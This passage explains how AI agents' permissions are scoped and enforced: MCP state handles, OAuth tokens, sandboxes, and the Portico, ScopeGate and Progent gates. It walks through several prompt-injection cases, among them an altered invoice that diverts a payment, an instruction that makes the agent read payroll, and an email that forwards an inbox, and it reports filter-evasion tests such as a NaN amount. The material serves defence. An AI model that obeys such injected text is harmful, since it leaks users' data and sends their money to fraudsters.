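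Sessions were also removed because their meaning depended on the host, and the server's author couldn't predict it. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed them (SEP-2567), reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open for as long as they ran. A basket tied to the session was therefore lost before the next call in ChatGPT, but shared by every conversation in a desktop application's window.

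A session also allowed only one of each kind of object, such as a basket or a browser. Alexander describes an agent that uses several subagents to research products for one order. They should all add to the same basket, but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they also share the browser and interfere with each other's pages, but separate sessions would give them separate baskets.

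Sessions also added traffic, because a server could show different tools in each one and a careful host had to fetch the list again every time. Twenty subagents using ten servers needed 200 requests to find out what tools existed, but ten would now be enough.

Few servers seem to have relied on sessions. Alexander cites an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, in which 90% didn't refer to the session ID in their own code and 2.5% stored application data under it. A language model classified the servers, and open-source projects may not resemble the servers that companies run privately. Sessions were removed without a transition period, so a host that supports both versions of the protocol still uses them with servers that haven't migrated.

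A server's tool list can no longer change as a side effect of a tool call, though it may still depend on the user's permissions. Previously, a database server might list only `connect_database` at first, then add `query` and `list_tables` once the model had connected. The `query` call did not specify the database, so it ran against whichever one the session had open, which is close to ambient authority. The server now lists all three tools from the start, and the model must designate the connection in each `query` call by passing the `connection_id` that `connect_database` returned.

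### A basket in two calls

The strings that replace session state are called handles. Alexander's example is a shop. The model starts with a call that has no arguments:

`{"name": "create_basket", "arguments": {}}`

The server creates an empty basket, stores it under a new identifier and returns the identifier in the result:

`{"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3"}`

The result is now part of the model's input. To put shoes in the basket, the model copies the identifier into its next call:

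`{"name": "add_item", "arguments": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3", "sku": "shoes"}}`

The server looks up `bsk_a1b2c3` in its storage and adds the item. If the basket has expired, the server should return an expiry error, and the model can create another basket. A later call to `checkout` with the same identifier completes the order.

The protocol doesn't distinguish `bsk_a1b2c3` from any other string. The schema has no handle type, and nothing in the protocol indicates to the host that `add_item` expects the output of `create_basket`. The model infers this from the names and descriptions. To keep handles out of its logs, a host would have to guess which strings were handles. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could add a marker.

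### The case for letting the model see handles

When the Model Context Protocol project announced the release candidate in May 2026, it argued that handles improve on sessions because a model can combine handles from different tools, reason about them and pass them from one step to the next. It could do none of this with an ID hidden in a header. The model can also decide, for each item, whether to share it. The shopping agent calls `create_basket` once and gives every subagent the same `basket_id`, and each subagent then calls `create_browser` for itself.

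Handles also persist better, because an application that saves its chat transcripts saves the handles in them. A user who reopens the chat on another device can carry on with the same basket, or send the handle to a colleague. The pattern is familiar from GitHub's server, which returns a number when it creates a pull request (a proposed code change). Other tools take that number to update or merge the pull request. Servers for Linear, Notion and Stripe work the same way.

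The maintainers base this on experience and give no measurements. Alexander writes that current models reliably carry file paths, web addresses and long random identifiers through a conversation, which fits with how people use coding agents, but he cites no test. He says this can fail if the model gets a character or two of an identifier wrong, or if the host drops the handle when it summarizes a long conversation. In the second case, he argues, a model that has forgotten the basket's identifier would probably have forgotten the basket's contents too, so a session wouldn't have helped.

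How much a copying error matters depends on the identifier's format. If the model gets one digit of a pull request number wrong, another pull request quite likely has that number, and the model may merge the wrong one. With a long random handle, a wrong character almost certainly produces a handle that doesn't exist, and the server returns an error. Alexander recommends opaque handles for a related reason, which is that a readable handle like `cart_user42_2026-03-11` can lead the model to make up the next one in the series.

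### Task handles, echoed state and Roots

Some tools take too long to answer in one reply. An optional extension, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, lets the server respond to a tool call with a task ID, a status and a lifetime. The host then polls for the result with `tasks/get`. If the server needs an answer from the user partway through, the host sends it with `tasks/update`. The host can also send `tasks/cancel`, but the server only has to acknowledge the request and may finish the work anyway. The host's code keeps the task ID, so the model never has to copy it. The maintainers removed an earlier request that listed all tasks because they couldn't safely limit it to the right caller without sessions.

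The security company Mindgard reports in *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (August 2026) that the proposal for the extension had four security points, but the published text has only three. The missing point required servers to check who was asking about a task. Without that check, anyone with a task ID can read the result, cancel the task or supply answers to it. If the server had asked the user to confirm a deletion, for example, a stranger could presumably confirm it.

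Mindgard, which sells security testing, is describing only the extension's own text when it says that nothing obliges a compliant server to check. MCP's general security guidance tells servers with logins to verify every request. Still, the omission seems worth fixing, particularly because the extension requires the host to put the task ID in the `Mcp-Name` header for use by load balancers. According to Mindgard, the extension also allows servers to use task IDs as bearer tokens, which grant access to whoever presents them. If a server does so, an operator who logs request headers would be logging working credentials.

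A server that needs input before it can finish a call can also avoid storing anything. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server returns its question with a string called `requestState`, which holds whatever the server needs to resume. The host gets the user's answer and repeats the original call, including both the answer and the string. The host must not read or alter the string, and the model isn't involved.

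The example in the release candidate announcement shows why tampering matters. The server asks the user, "Delete 3 files?" and attaches a `requestState` of `eyJzdGVwIjoxLCJmaWxlcyI6WyJhIiwiYiIsImMiXX0=`. This is base64, which writes data as plain characters without encrypting it, and it decodes to `{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`. A dishonest host could get the user's approval, replace the file names and send the string back. To prevent this, the final specification requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker controlled it and, if it affects access to anything, to protect it with a cryptographic check that fails after any change. Servers should also include the user's identity, a short expiry and a fingerprint of the original request, so that nobody can use the string for a different user or call. Someone could still send the string twice before it expires, so a server for which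 that matters has to keep its own record of uses.

The revision also deprecates Roots, a feature that lets a server ask the host which directories it should work in. Roots will keep working for at least a year. The maintainers suggest replacing it with tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration. A person chooses the directory in the configuration and the model can't change it, whereas the model writes the path in a tool parameter. In either case, a local server without a sandbox can open files elsewhere, because its access comes from the user's account and not from the path. Hardy's compiler could likewise overwrite the billing file because it had its own permission to write there.

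### What the specification requires of a handle

MCP's documents use "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations that a developer may ignore with good reason. Most of the wording about handles is weaker than either. The part of *Tools* that covers handles is explicitly guidance, and Alexander introduces his own advice with "None of the following is normative."

*Tools* puts it most clearly: for servers with logins, "a handle is a name, not a capability." The server should check on every call that the user making it may use the basket. Alexander compares the handle to the address of a Google document, which can sit in a browser's history without harm because an access list decides who can open the document. MCP has therefore deliberately taken the access-list side of the old argument. *Security Best Practices* has the strongest wording: "MCP servers MUST NOT treat possession of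 a state handle as authentication." It recommends storing each basket under the user's ID as well as the handle, with the ID taken from the verified login, not from anything the caller typed.

Servers without logins can't do this. Alexander and *Tools* both accept that on such servers the handle has to be a bearer token, which is hard to reconcile with the flat prohibition in *Security Best Practices*. The prohibition probably means that a server may let an anonymous caller use a basket but may not treat the handle as proof of who the caller is.

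| Question | State handle, such as `basket_id` | Task ID | `requestState` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries it between calls? | The model | The host | The host |
| Does it have to resist guessing or tampering? | Recommended | Yes, according to Mindgard | Yes, if it affects access or what the server does |
| Does the server have to tie it to the user? | Recommended; possession must not count as authentication | Not in the extension's own text, according to Mindgard | Recommended |
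| Can a holder derive a weaker one? | Only if the server's author writes a tool for it | No | No |
| Can the giver revoke it? | Through expiry or a deletion tool, both optional | The server sets a lifetime | Short expiry recommended |

In the shopping example, the subagents need to add items, but without attenuation the `basket_id` they receive also works in `checkout`. The server's author could add a tool that creates an add-only handle, though nothing in the specification suggests it. A host can get the same effect more crudely by leaving `checkout` off the subagents' tool lists.

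The main agent also can't revoke one subagent's access without deleting the basket for all of them, because every subagent holds the same string. A server could issue each subagent a separate handle that forwards to the basket, much as Alice's forwarding objects did for Carol, but the server's author would have to build this too.

### Replaying a leaked handle

Security companies soon pointed out that a visible handle is easier to steal. Backslash Security argues that handle hijacking replaces session hijacking. The handle now appears in the text of the conversation, where the old version's session ID did not, and anyone who has the handle can gain access. Akamai, which sells network security, credited the revision with ending session hijacking at the protocol level, but objected that it leaves developers to build the important security boundaries themselves.

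Alexander had already conceded most of this. He expects handles to turn up in chat logs, clipboards and the instructions that agents write for subagents, and disputes only that the danger is new. MCP's Python library looked up sessions by ID without checking that the caller was the user who had opened the session, so anyone with a login and a stolen ID could take over that session. The flaw was in one library, but a developer could repeat it with handles by forgetting the same check.

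The Agentic AI Foundation gives the same answer in its deployment guidance. An identifier on a request isn't evidence that the agent may use it, and the server has to check ownership on every call. The guidance also recommends giving the server's own credentials no more access than its tools need. For servers without logins, Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. (One of his examples, the version 4 UUID, has 122, which makes no practical difference.)

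The sample handle falls well short of this, which matters because developers copy examples even when they are only illustrations. If `a1b2c3` stands for any six lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, and an attacker making a thousand guesses a second could try them all in 25 days. If a million baskets were active, the attacker would probably guess a valid handle within seconds.

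Random bits stop attackers from guessing a handle but not from copying it. Expiry limits how long a copied handle works. Only the ownership check stops a stranger from using a copy. It also blocks an attack in which the stranger plants a handle instead of stealing one. For example, an email might tell the assistant to continue with a basket that the sender created. On a server without logins, the model would add the user's order to the sender's basket, where the sender could read it.

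The ownership check doesn't help when the user's own agent is misled. Suppose the firm's accounting server gives each supplier record a random handle and checks on every call that the record belongs to the firm. The fraudster who altered the paper supplier's invoice has no handle that would pass. But the server also offers `update_supplier`, since suppliers sometimes change banks. The model reads the new account number in the invoice, calls `update_supplier` with the paper supplier's handle and that number, then calls `pay_supplier` with the same handle. Both calls pass the check because the firm owns the record, and the money goes to the fraudster.

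## Authority borrowed from the user: access tokens and coding agents

The accounting server in the last section checks that a supplier record belongs to the firm making the request before acting on it. It identifies the firm from an access token, a string that a login service issues after an employee signs in and that the host attaches to each request. Companies already control their employees' access to software this way. Many security teams would like to manage agents similarly, by giving each one an identity that servers can verify and permissions that fit its job.

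### The case for giving agents an identity

If the firm's assistant uses an employee's own login and deletes a supplier record, the accounting server's log shows that the employee deleted it. Disabling the login would stop the assistant, but it would also stop the employee from working.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own account in Entra, the directory where many companies keep staff accounts. Nadim Abdo, who runs identity and network access at Microsoft, explains in Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) that a separate account lets an organization distinguish what a person did from what an agent did on that person's behalf. The account also records who owns the agent. A server that accepts any caller with the right secret string can't log who did what, because the string doesn't identify who presented it.

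Revocation is also simpler. Alice could cut off Bob's access to Carol only because she had set up forwarding objects in advance. An administrator can disable an agent's account without such preparation and without knowing what the agent could reach. Microsoft claims that its new controls can contain a risky agent without locking out the employee, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. Many servers check a token's signature without contacting the login service, so a token issued before the cutoff may keep working until it expires.

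Most of the necessary software already exists. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, Microsoft creates the agent's identity, an administrator assigns roles to it, and Foundry issues a scoped token when the agent calls a tool such as cloud storage, so no password has to appear in the prompt or the code. Foundry can also obtain, exchange and refresh tokens on its own servers. Without this, every new tool needs its own scope, consent screen, cache and retry logic (Microsoft, 2026), and a developer who writes these by hand for a hundred tools will probably make mistakes.

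Central management also creates single points of failure. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that agents in Entra come from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the login credentials and each agent's identity holds the permissions, so someone who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as every agent created from it.

Michael Schwartz, whose company Gluu sells identity software, told a conference on MCP that "identity is the key for accountability, not authorization," according to Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*. Whether a request should succeed may depend on facts unrelated to who is asking, such as a data-sharing agreement between two organizations.

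### How a host gets a token

MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a user authorize one program to use another service without giving that program their password. The host asks for access, an authorization server handles the login and issues an access token, and the MCP server accepts or rejects the token.

Support for authorization is optional in MCP, and a server running on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from its environment instead. For a remote file server that does use it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out roughly this sequence:

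1. The host sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a document about itself and the permission required, for example `scope="files:read"`.
2. The host reads the document to find the authorization server, and identifies itself there with a client ID.
3. The host makes up a random secret and opens the user's browser at the login page. The address includes a hash of the secret, the scope, and a `resource` field that names the file server.
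4. The user signs in and approves. The authorization server sends a one-time code back to the host through the browser.
5. The host exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. Someone who intercepted the code couldn't do this without the secret.
6. The host attaches the token to every later request, and the file server checks it each time.

The model writes a call to `read_file` with a path, and the host adds the access token when it sends the call. Because the token isn't in the model's context, an injected instruction can't get the model to reveal it unless a tool can read it from where the host stores it.

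The `resource` field sets the token's audience, the server the token is meant for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token issued for another server. If the firm's assistant sends a token to the exchange-rate server, that server's operator can't use it at the bank. This protection depends on the authorization server supporting audiences, and according to the specification, not all do.

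For the same reason, an MCP server that calls another service must not pass along the token it received. Suppose the file server stores its documents with a cloud company. If it forwarded the employee's token, the cloud company would have to accept a token meant for the file server, and the company's log might not show that the file server made the request. The file server needs to get a separate token from the cloud company's authorization server.

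### Scopes that accumulate

A scope is a label for a kind of permission, and each service defines its own. When the assistant first tries to save a file with its `files:read` token, the server rejects the request and lists `files:write` as the required scope. The host then asks the user for another approval, a process the specification calls step-up authorization.

The new request includes both scopes because, under Model Context Protocol, hosts should combine the scopes they requested earlier with those the server now requires. Otherwise the assistant would gain permission to write but lose permission to read. The Agentic AI Foundation says this helps with long tasks, in which an agent discovers what it needs as it goes. But the procedure only adds scopes, so an assistant that needed to save one file in the morning can still overwrite files in the afternoon. A refresh token, which a host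 uses to get new access tokens without another login, can extend this access for much longer.

### What the specification calls a confused deputy

MCP's documents use Hardy's term, "confused deputy", for an attack on MCP proxies, servers that connect many hosts to one outside service. The documents trace the attack to the combination of a shared client ID, open registration and a consent cookie.

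A proxy for a calendar company might register with the company once and use the same client ID for every host. When an employee connects through the proxy and approves access, the company's login page stores a cookie in the browser so that it needn't ask again. An attacker then registers a program with the proxy, gives a return address under their control, and sends the employee a link. When the employee clicks it, the calendar company recognizes the proxy's client ID and the cookie, skips the consent screen, and sends a code to the proxy. The proxy then sends its own code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges that code for a token.

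The proxy has used the employee's consent for a program the employee never approved, which makes it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. To prevent this, the specification has the proxy ask the user about each newly registered program before contacting the outside service. This stops a stranger from getting a token, but it wouldn't have prevented the error with the altered invoice, where the firm's own assistant had a valid token and sent the wrong account number with it.

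### Token exchange

The ban on forwarding tokens leaves a server that works for a user in need of another token for the next service. RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), is an internet standard for getting one. The server sends the token it has to an authorization server, names the service it wants to call, and may ask for fewer scopes. It can include a second token to prove its own identity. The new token can then record both parties:

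```
{
  "aud":   "https://files.example.com",
  "sub":   "employee@firm.example",
  "act":   {"sub": "invoice-assistant"},
  "scope": "files:read"
}
```

Here `sub` is the employee whose access the token represents, and `act` is the agent using it. If the agent delegates to another agent, the token can list all the earlier actors for logging, but a server must base its decision only on the user and the current actor.

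An agent with broad access could use token exchange to get a narrower token for a subagent, which is a form of attenuation. Unlike Miller's wrappers, this requires the authorization server's cooperation, and the agent can request only permissions that the service has already defined.

Microsoft's October 2026 post *Designing Least-Privilege Tool Access for AI Agents with Microsoft Foundry* builds on these ideas. It argues that an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires, under the correct identity, rather than broad access in case it needs a tool later. It also says a record should explain each decision to allow or deny access.

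Earlier that month, Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions, which is meant to put this into practice. In an example from Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, an agent that analyses accounting documents starts with no standing permissions. It receives only the access its task requires, never more than its user has, and loses that access as the task changes or ends. These are the vendor's goals for a new product, and the coverage reports no test of how closely the software can match permissions to a task. Help Net Security also notes that an agent with exactly the right access can still read a malicious instruction in a document and act on it.

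### Which file?

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarize `invoices/paper-09.pdf` and email the summary to the supplier. A line in the invoice says that the summary must include the totals from the firm's payroll, and the model believes it:

`{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "payroll/october.xlsx"}}`

The host attaches the employee's token. The file server confirms that the token is for this server, hasn't expired and includes `files:read`, and that the employee may open the payroll folder. It then returns the file. The task needed one invoice, but the `files:read` scope covers every file the employee can read and can't specify a single invoice.

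Scopes like this are common. Microsoft's delegated permission `Files.Read` lets an agent read a user's files once the user or an administrator consents, and Microsoft describes this access as limited to that user's data. The limit helps prevent one user from seeing another's data. Microsoft's *Least privilege AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an app that reports on customers' share portfolios and must not show one customer another's trades. A server can enforce this by taking the customer's identity from the token. However, the agent can still read the payroll file, because it falls within the data the user's permission covers.

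Defenders of OAuth can reply that scopes don't have to be this coarse. A file server could define a scope such as `files:read:paper-09`. MCP allows this, since a server may determine which scopes it requires from a request's arguments.

Longer conditions don't fit well into a label. RFC 9396, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023), replaces the label with a structured description, which the user approves and the token then carries. For the invoice, it might be:

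```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type":       "file_access",
  "locations":  ["https://files.example.com"],
  "actions":    ["read"],
  "identifier": "paper-09"
}]
```

One of the standard's examples is a payment, with fields for the amount, the creditor's name and the creditor's account number. If the small firm's bank accepted such tokens, the employee could approve 1,840 to the account on file, and the bank would refuse to send the money to the fraudster's account. But MCP's authorization page doesn't build on RFC 9396, so a host and server would have to agree separately to use it.

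Relationship-based access control stores detailed permissions in a database instead of in the token. Google described its version, Zanzibar, in 2019. The database stores short facts, such as "task 381 is a reader of paper-09", and the file server looks for a matching fact on every request. The host adds the fact when the task starts and deletes it when the task ends. Since the token only has to identify the task, the firm can change what the task can access without issuing a new token.

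Any of these would have blocked the payroll request, so the problem is the coarse scopes that services offer, not tokens themselves. A token that permits one action on one file comes close to being a capability. It still matters who names the file. If the employee clicks on the invoice, the host can name it, as it did with the paper supplier. If the server derives the scope from the model's request, it will ask the employee to approve access to `payroll/october.xlsx`. The employee then has to notice that something is wrong, which becomes less likely the more often such requests appear.

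A host can also undo the benefit of narrow tokens by attaching whichever one matches the path in the model's call. If the host keeps tokens for fifty files from several tasks, the model can read all fifty. It can avoid this by getting a fresh token for each call, as some of the systems in the next section do.

### Coding agents and the user's account

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often use no token to access the most important resources. They run on a programmer's machine and start commands under the programmer's operating-system account. Without further limits, those commands can read the programmer's private keys, change any project and upload the results. This gives the agent the same ambient authority as the word processor that could delete its user's tax returns, but the agent also reads bug reports and web pages written by strangers.

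Both products limit this authority with rules about commands and with a sandbox. In Claude Code, a settings file lists what the agent may do freely, what requires approval and what it may never do:

```
{"permissions": {
  "allow": ["Bash(npm run test *)"],
  "deny":  ["Read(./.env)"]
}}
```

The first rule lets the agent run the project's tests without asking. The second stops its file-reading tool from opening `.env`, a file that often contains passwords. Deny rules take precedence over allow rules, and file rules can use wildcards to cover whole directories. Claude Code also checks each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run the tests doesn't extend to a deletion command chained after them.

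Codex has rules that match the opening words of a command. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, does not match `gh pr merge`. Each rule can allow a command, ask the user or forbid it, and if several rules match, the strictest one applies.

Rules like these are easy to read and work with the tools programmers already use, but they are less reliable at describing effects. According to Anthropic's documentation, patterns for a command's arguments are fragile. For instance, a rule that restricts the download program `curl` to one website can fail to match when an option comes before the address, and a permitted address can redirect to another site. The command `npm run test`, in the test rule above, runs whatever script the project defines under the name `test`, so an agent that can edit the project can change what the command does. Denying the file-reading tool access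 to `.env` doesn't stop a Python program that the agent wrote from opening the file.

A sandbox covers these cases because the operating system enforces it on the running process and anything that process starts, whatever the command looked like. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, it lets commands write only in the working directory and sends network traffic through a proxy that checks each destination against a list. Codex has a similar mode that confines writing to the project and leaves the network off unless the user enables it. Both usually restrict reading much less than writing, because compilers and other tools need files from all over the machine. Microsoft now sells a sandbox for companies, Execution Containers, which Clubic reports became generally available in early October 2026.

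Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains a similar decision for Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for keeping cloud systems running. Having a person review each action was safer but left the agent little autonomy, while standing credentials preserved its autonomy but raised the risk, so Microsoft moved the controls from the model to the software around it.

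### A path and an open directory

A sandbox still gives every program inside it the same permissions. If the agent runs a small tool to convert one invoice, the tool can change the rest of the project too. WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, allows each program to have its own permissions. A WebAssembly program can open files or use the network only by calling functions that the surrounding runtime supplies. WASI is a standard set of these functions for resources such as files, clocks and network connections.

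To give a program some files, the user names a directory when starting it:

`wasmtime run --dir=invoices convert.wasm`

The runtime opens `invoices` and gives the program a handle to it. To open a file, the program presents the handle and a path relative to that directory. The runtime refuses if the path leads outside the directory, whether through `..` or through a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). No path will work for a directory to which the program has no handle.

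A rule could instead permit any path beginning with `invoices/`. Software checks the path string against the rule, and the operating system later looks up the same string to find the file. An attacker who can replace `invoices/latest.pdf` with a symbolic link to the programmer's private key may get access to the key, even though the rule was meant to allow only invoices. A careful checker follows the link first, but the attacker may still be able to switch the file after the check and before the file is opened. With a WASI handle, the runtime does the check as part of opening the file.

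Microsoft's Wassette, released as open source in 2025, is an MCP server that loads WebAssembly programs and offers their functions to the model as tools. Each program can use only the directories, network hosts and environment variables listed in its own policy. A converter with access only to the `invoices` directory can't read the programmer's keys, even if its author is malicious.

But only the tool gets a handle. The model still writes a path, so a misled model can give the converter the path to the wrong invoice in the right directory. Wassette also offers tools for changing a program's permissions, and a host that lets the model call them without approval loses most of the protection. Much of the software a coding agent runs, including compilers, package managers and the project's own tests, has not been prepared for WASI, so the operating system's sandbox is the practical choice for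 it.

### Permissions that end with the need

Sandboxes and permission rules usually stay the same for a whole session. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) studies what happens when an agent needs a file for only part of its task. It presents Portico, a program that sits between the model and its tools and grants permissions that expire once the reason for them is gone.

In the paper's main example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. A contract written before the task begins lets the agent use the first file and its test from the start. It lists the second file as available on request and forbids `notes/packaging.md`, which is unrelated to the task.

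When the model requests the serialization file, Portico checks the request against the contract and creates handles such as `g0001:r1`, which appear among the model's options on its next turn. The model reads and edits the file by passing a handle. Once the tests pass, Portico removes the handles from the options and rejects any later call that uses them. Portico extends or ends a permission only in response to events it trusts, such as the result of a test it started or a person's approval. Model output stating that the file is still needed or that the work is finished doesn't change the permission.

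Portico looks up each short handle among the task's live permissions, as a Unix kernel does with a file descriptor, so guessing a handle gives no extra access. It also checks that the handle covers the requested file and operation.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with setups that allowed broader access on 68 small coding tasks, running each task five times with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model. One of these setups, a coarse sandbox, confined the agent to its workspace, blocked sensitive paths and restricted the network. It was roughly comparable to the sandboxes in commercial coding agents, though the study didn't test those products. One version of Portico granted only the initial permissions.

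| Measure | Full access | Fixed list of permissions | Coarse sandbox | Portico, initial permissions only | Portico, with requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of forbidden actions, 17 tasks with tempting files | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tasks completed, 37 tasks that often needed extra files | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Runs that stayed in scope, same 37 tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
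| Runs that stayed in scope, 14 tasks with hostile or misleading text | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the contract that Portico enforced also defined which actions counted as forbidden. The completion figures are more informative. An agent confined to its initial permissions could complete only about a fifth of the tasks in the second group. When it could request more permissions, it also completed most of the remaining tasks.

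To isolate the effect of expiry, Santos-Grueiro built a second system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both systems completed all 10 runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, Portico refused in every run and the other system allowed it in every run. In six other cases, the model used a permission once and then encountered an instruction to use it again to write a file, change version control or make a network request. Portico blocked all six attempts, and the other system carried them out. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed. Since the attempts were set up in advance, they don't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission in ordinary work, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that they do.

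Rejecting expired handles mattered more than hiding them from the model. A variant of Portico that left every option visible but applied the same checks also carried out no forbidden actions. It blocked 84 improper requests on one group of tasks, where Portico blocked 67, and 39 on another, where Portico blocked 48.

In a main set of 14 tasks from real Python projects such as Flask and Requests, every arrangement completed all 14 with no forbidden actions. Permission expiry did cause failures in supplementary runs with other models. Portico completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the system that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and in other cases the model didn't ask for it again. A person watching a coding agent might respond to such failures by switching to full access.

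Somebody also has to write the contracts. Eight templates covered the study's controlled tasks, but Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. Portico is only as good as its contract. In one test, Santos-Grueiro changed the timeout contract so that the agent could request the packaging notes, and Portico let the agent read them.

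## Checking every call: policy gates and signed permission tokens

A policy gate is deterministic code that sits between the model and its tools. The model still writes ordinary names and arguments, but the gate checks each call against rules the model can't change and runs the call only if the rules allow it.

The argument for gates is that a name is harmless until a program acts on it. The fraudster's account number can appear in the model's output as long as no program sends money to that account. A gate's rules usually list what is permitted, so the gate blocks payments to a new account until an operator adds it. The list that Hardy rejected for his compiler instead named forbidden files. A company can also put a gate in front of its existing tools without changing the model or the services behind the tools.

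### ScopeGate and the altered invoice

ScopeGate is the checking program that Mellafe Zuvic proposed alongside the audit of agent frameworks. For the small firm's payment tool, its rules might look like this, in simplified notation:

```
"send_payment": {
  "allowed_args":      {"account": ["paper supplier's", "landlord's"]},
  "amount_ceiling":    2000,
  "needs_idempotency": true
}
```

The model has read the altered invoice and calls `send_payment` with the fraudster's account and an amount of 1,840. ScopeGate checks a call in five stages:

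1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for the tool in its policy and refuses any tool that isn't there. It finds `send_payment` and continues.
2. **Authorization.** It compares each restricted argument with the permitted values. The fraudster's account isn't among them, so it refuses the call and the money stays in the bank.
3. **Money ceiling.** If the model had used the account on file, ScopeGate would next check that the amount is a finite number from 0 to 2,000.
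4. **Idempotency.** The host, not the model, has to supply an idempotency key, a label by which a payment service can recognize a repeated request. ScopeGate only checks that the key exists, so the payment service still has to reject the duplicate.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows a call only after it passes every stage, and treats any error during the checks as a refusal.

The rules check each argument separately, so they can't require a particular amount to go to a particular account. A misled model could still send the paper supplier's 1,840 to the landlord. The payment tool that the host bound to one supplier in advance was more restrictive, but it only worked when the host could identify which supplier the employee meant.

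The list of accounts must also come from a source the model can't write to. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy element derived from model output, even indirectly, and requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation. ScopeGate therefore couldn't safely load its list from the accounting server described earlier, where the model can change a supplier's bank details with `update_supplier`.

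In a small set of tests, Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 unauthorized calls designed to evade the checks through changes of case, invisible characters, look-alike letters, wrong data types and odd amounts. The current version allowed none of them. An earlier prototype had allowed one, whose amount was NaN, the value computers use for "not a number". Checking whether NaN is greater than any number gives false, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than the ceiling doesn't refuse it.

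In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed output and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls from two models.

The results on attacks aren't surprising, since comparing a value with a short list is simple. The 10 legitimate calls are the weakest part of the evidence, because a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all 10. The tests ran ScopeGate only inside the host, although Mellafe Zuvic suggests it could run as a separate proxy or gateway. Wherever it runs, it protects only the calls that pass through it, so a coding agent that can use a shell and find the firm's bank key could contact the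 bank directly.

### Progent's rules and how they change

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a gate with a richer language for rules. A rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when its arguments meet a set of conditions. Since the conditions can cover several arguments together, the firm can give each supplier its own limit:

```
allow send_payment when account == "paper supplier's" and amount <= 2000
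allow send_payment when account == "landlord's"       and amount <= 900
```

In Progent, rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it tells the model why it blocked the call so the model can carry on with the rest of the task.

Progent can also change the rules while the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the assistant is allowed only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the assistant now needs permission to read mail and send Slack messages. After it looks up the user's Slack name, the policy can restrict the messages to that name. One of the emails it then reads contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

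A language model drafts the initial policy and proposes changes to it. Progent accepts a change automatically only if it narrows the policy, meaning that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows.

To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If the firm's limit for the paper supplier fell from 2,000 to 1,840, no such call would exist. If the limit rose to 5,000, a payment of 3,000 would be newly allowed, so Progent would require approval. An injected instruction might lead the language model to propose `send_email`, but Progent wouldn't add that permission without approval.

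Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injected instructions in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many of its users' tasks as it did without Progent. The agent and the policy writer were both GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

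The researchers set Progent to approve every expansion, to represent a careless user, so these runs did not test the solver's guarantee. The low rates therefore show mainly that the policy writer seldom proposed a permission the attacker needed. The initial policy, without any updates, had already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions gave a lower rate than approving them all, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Human review reduced the rate to zero, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would notice a malicious address.

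Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed a reviewer's approval. But the reviewer may have little information to judge a request to add a supplier's new account.

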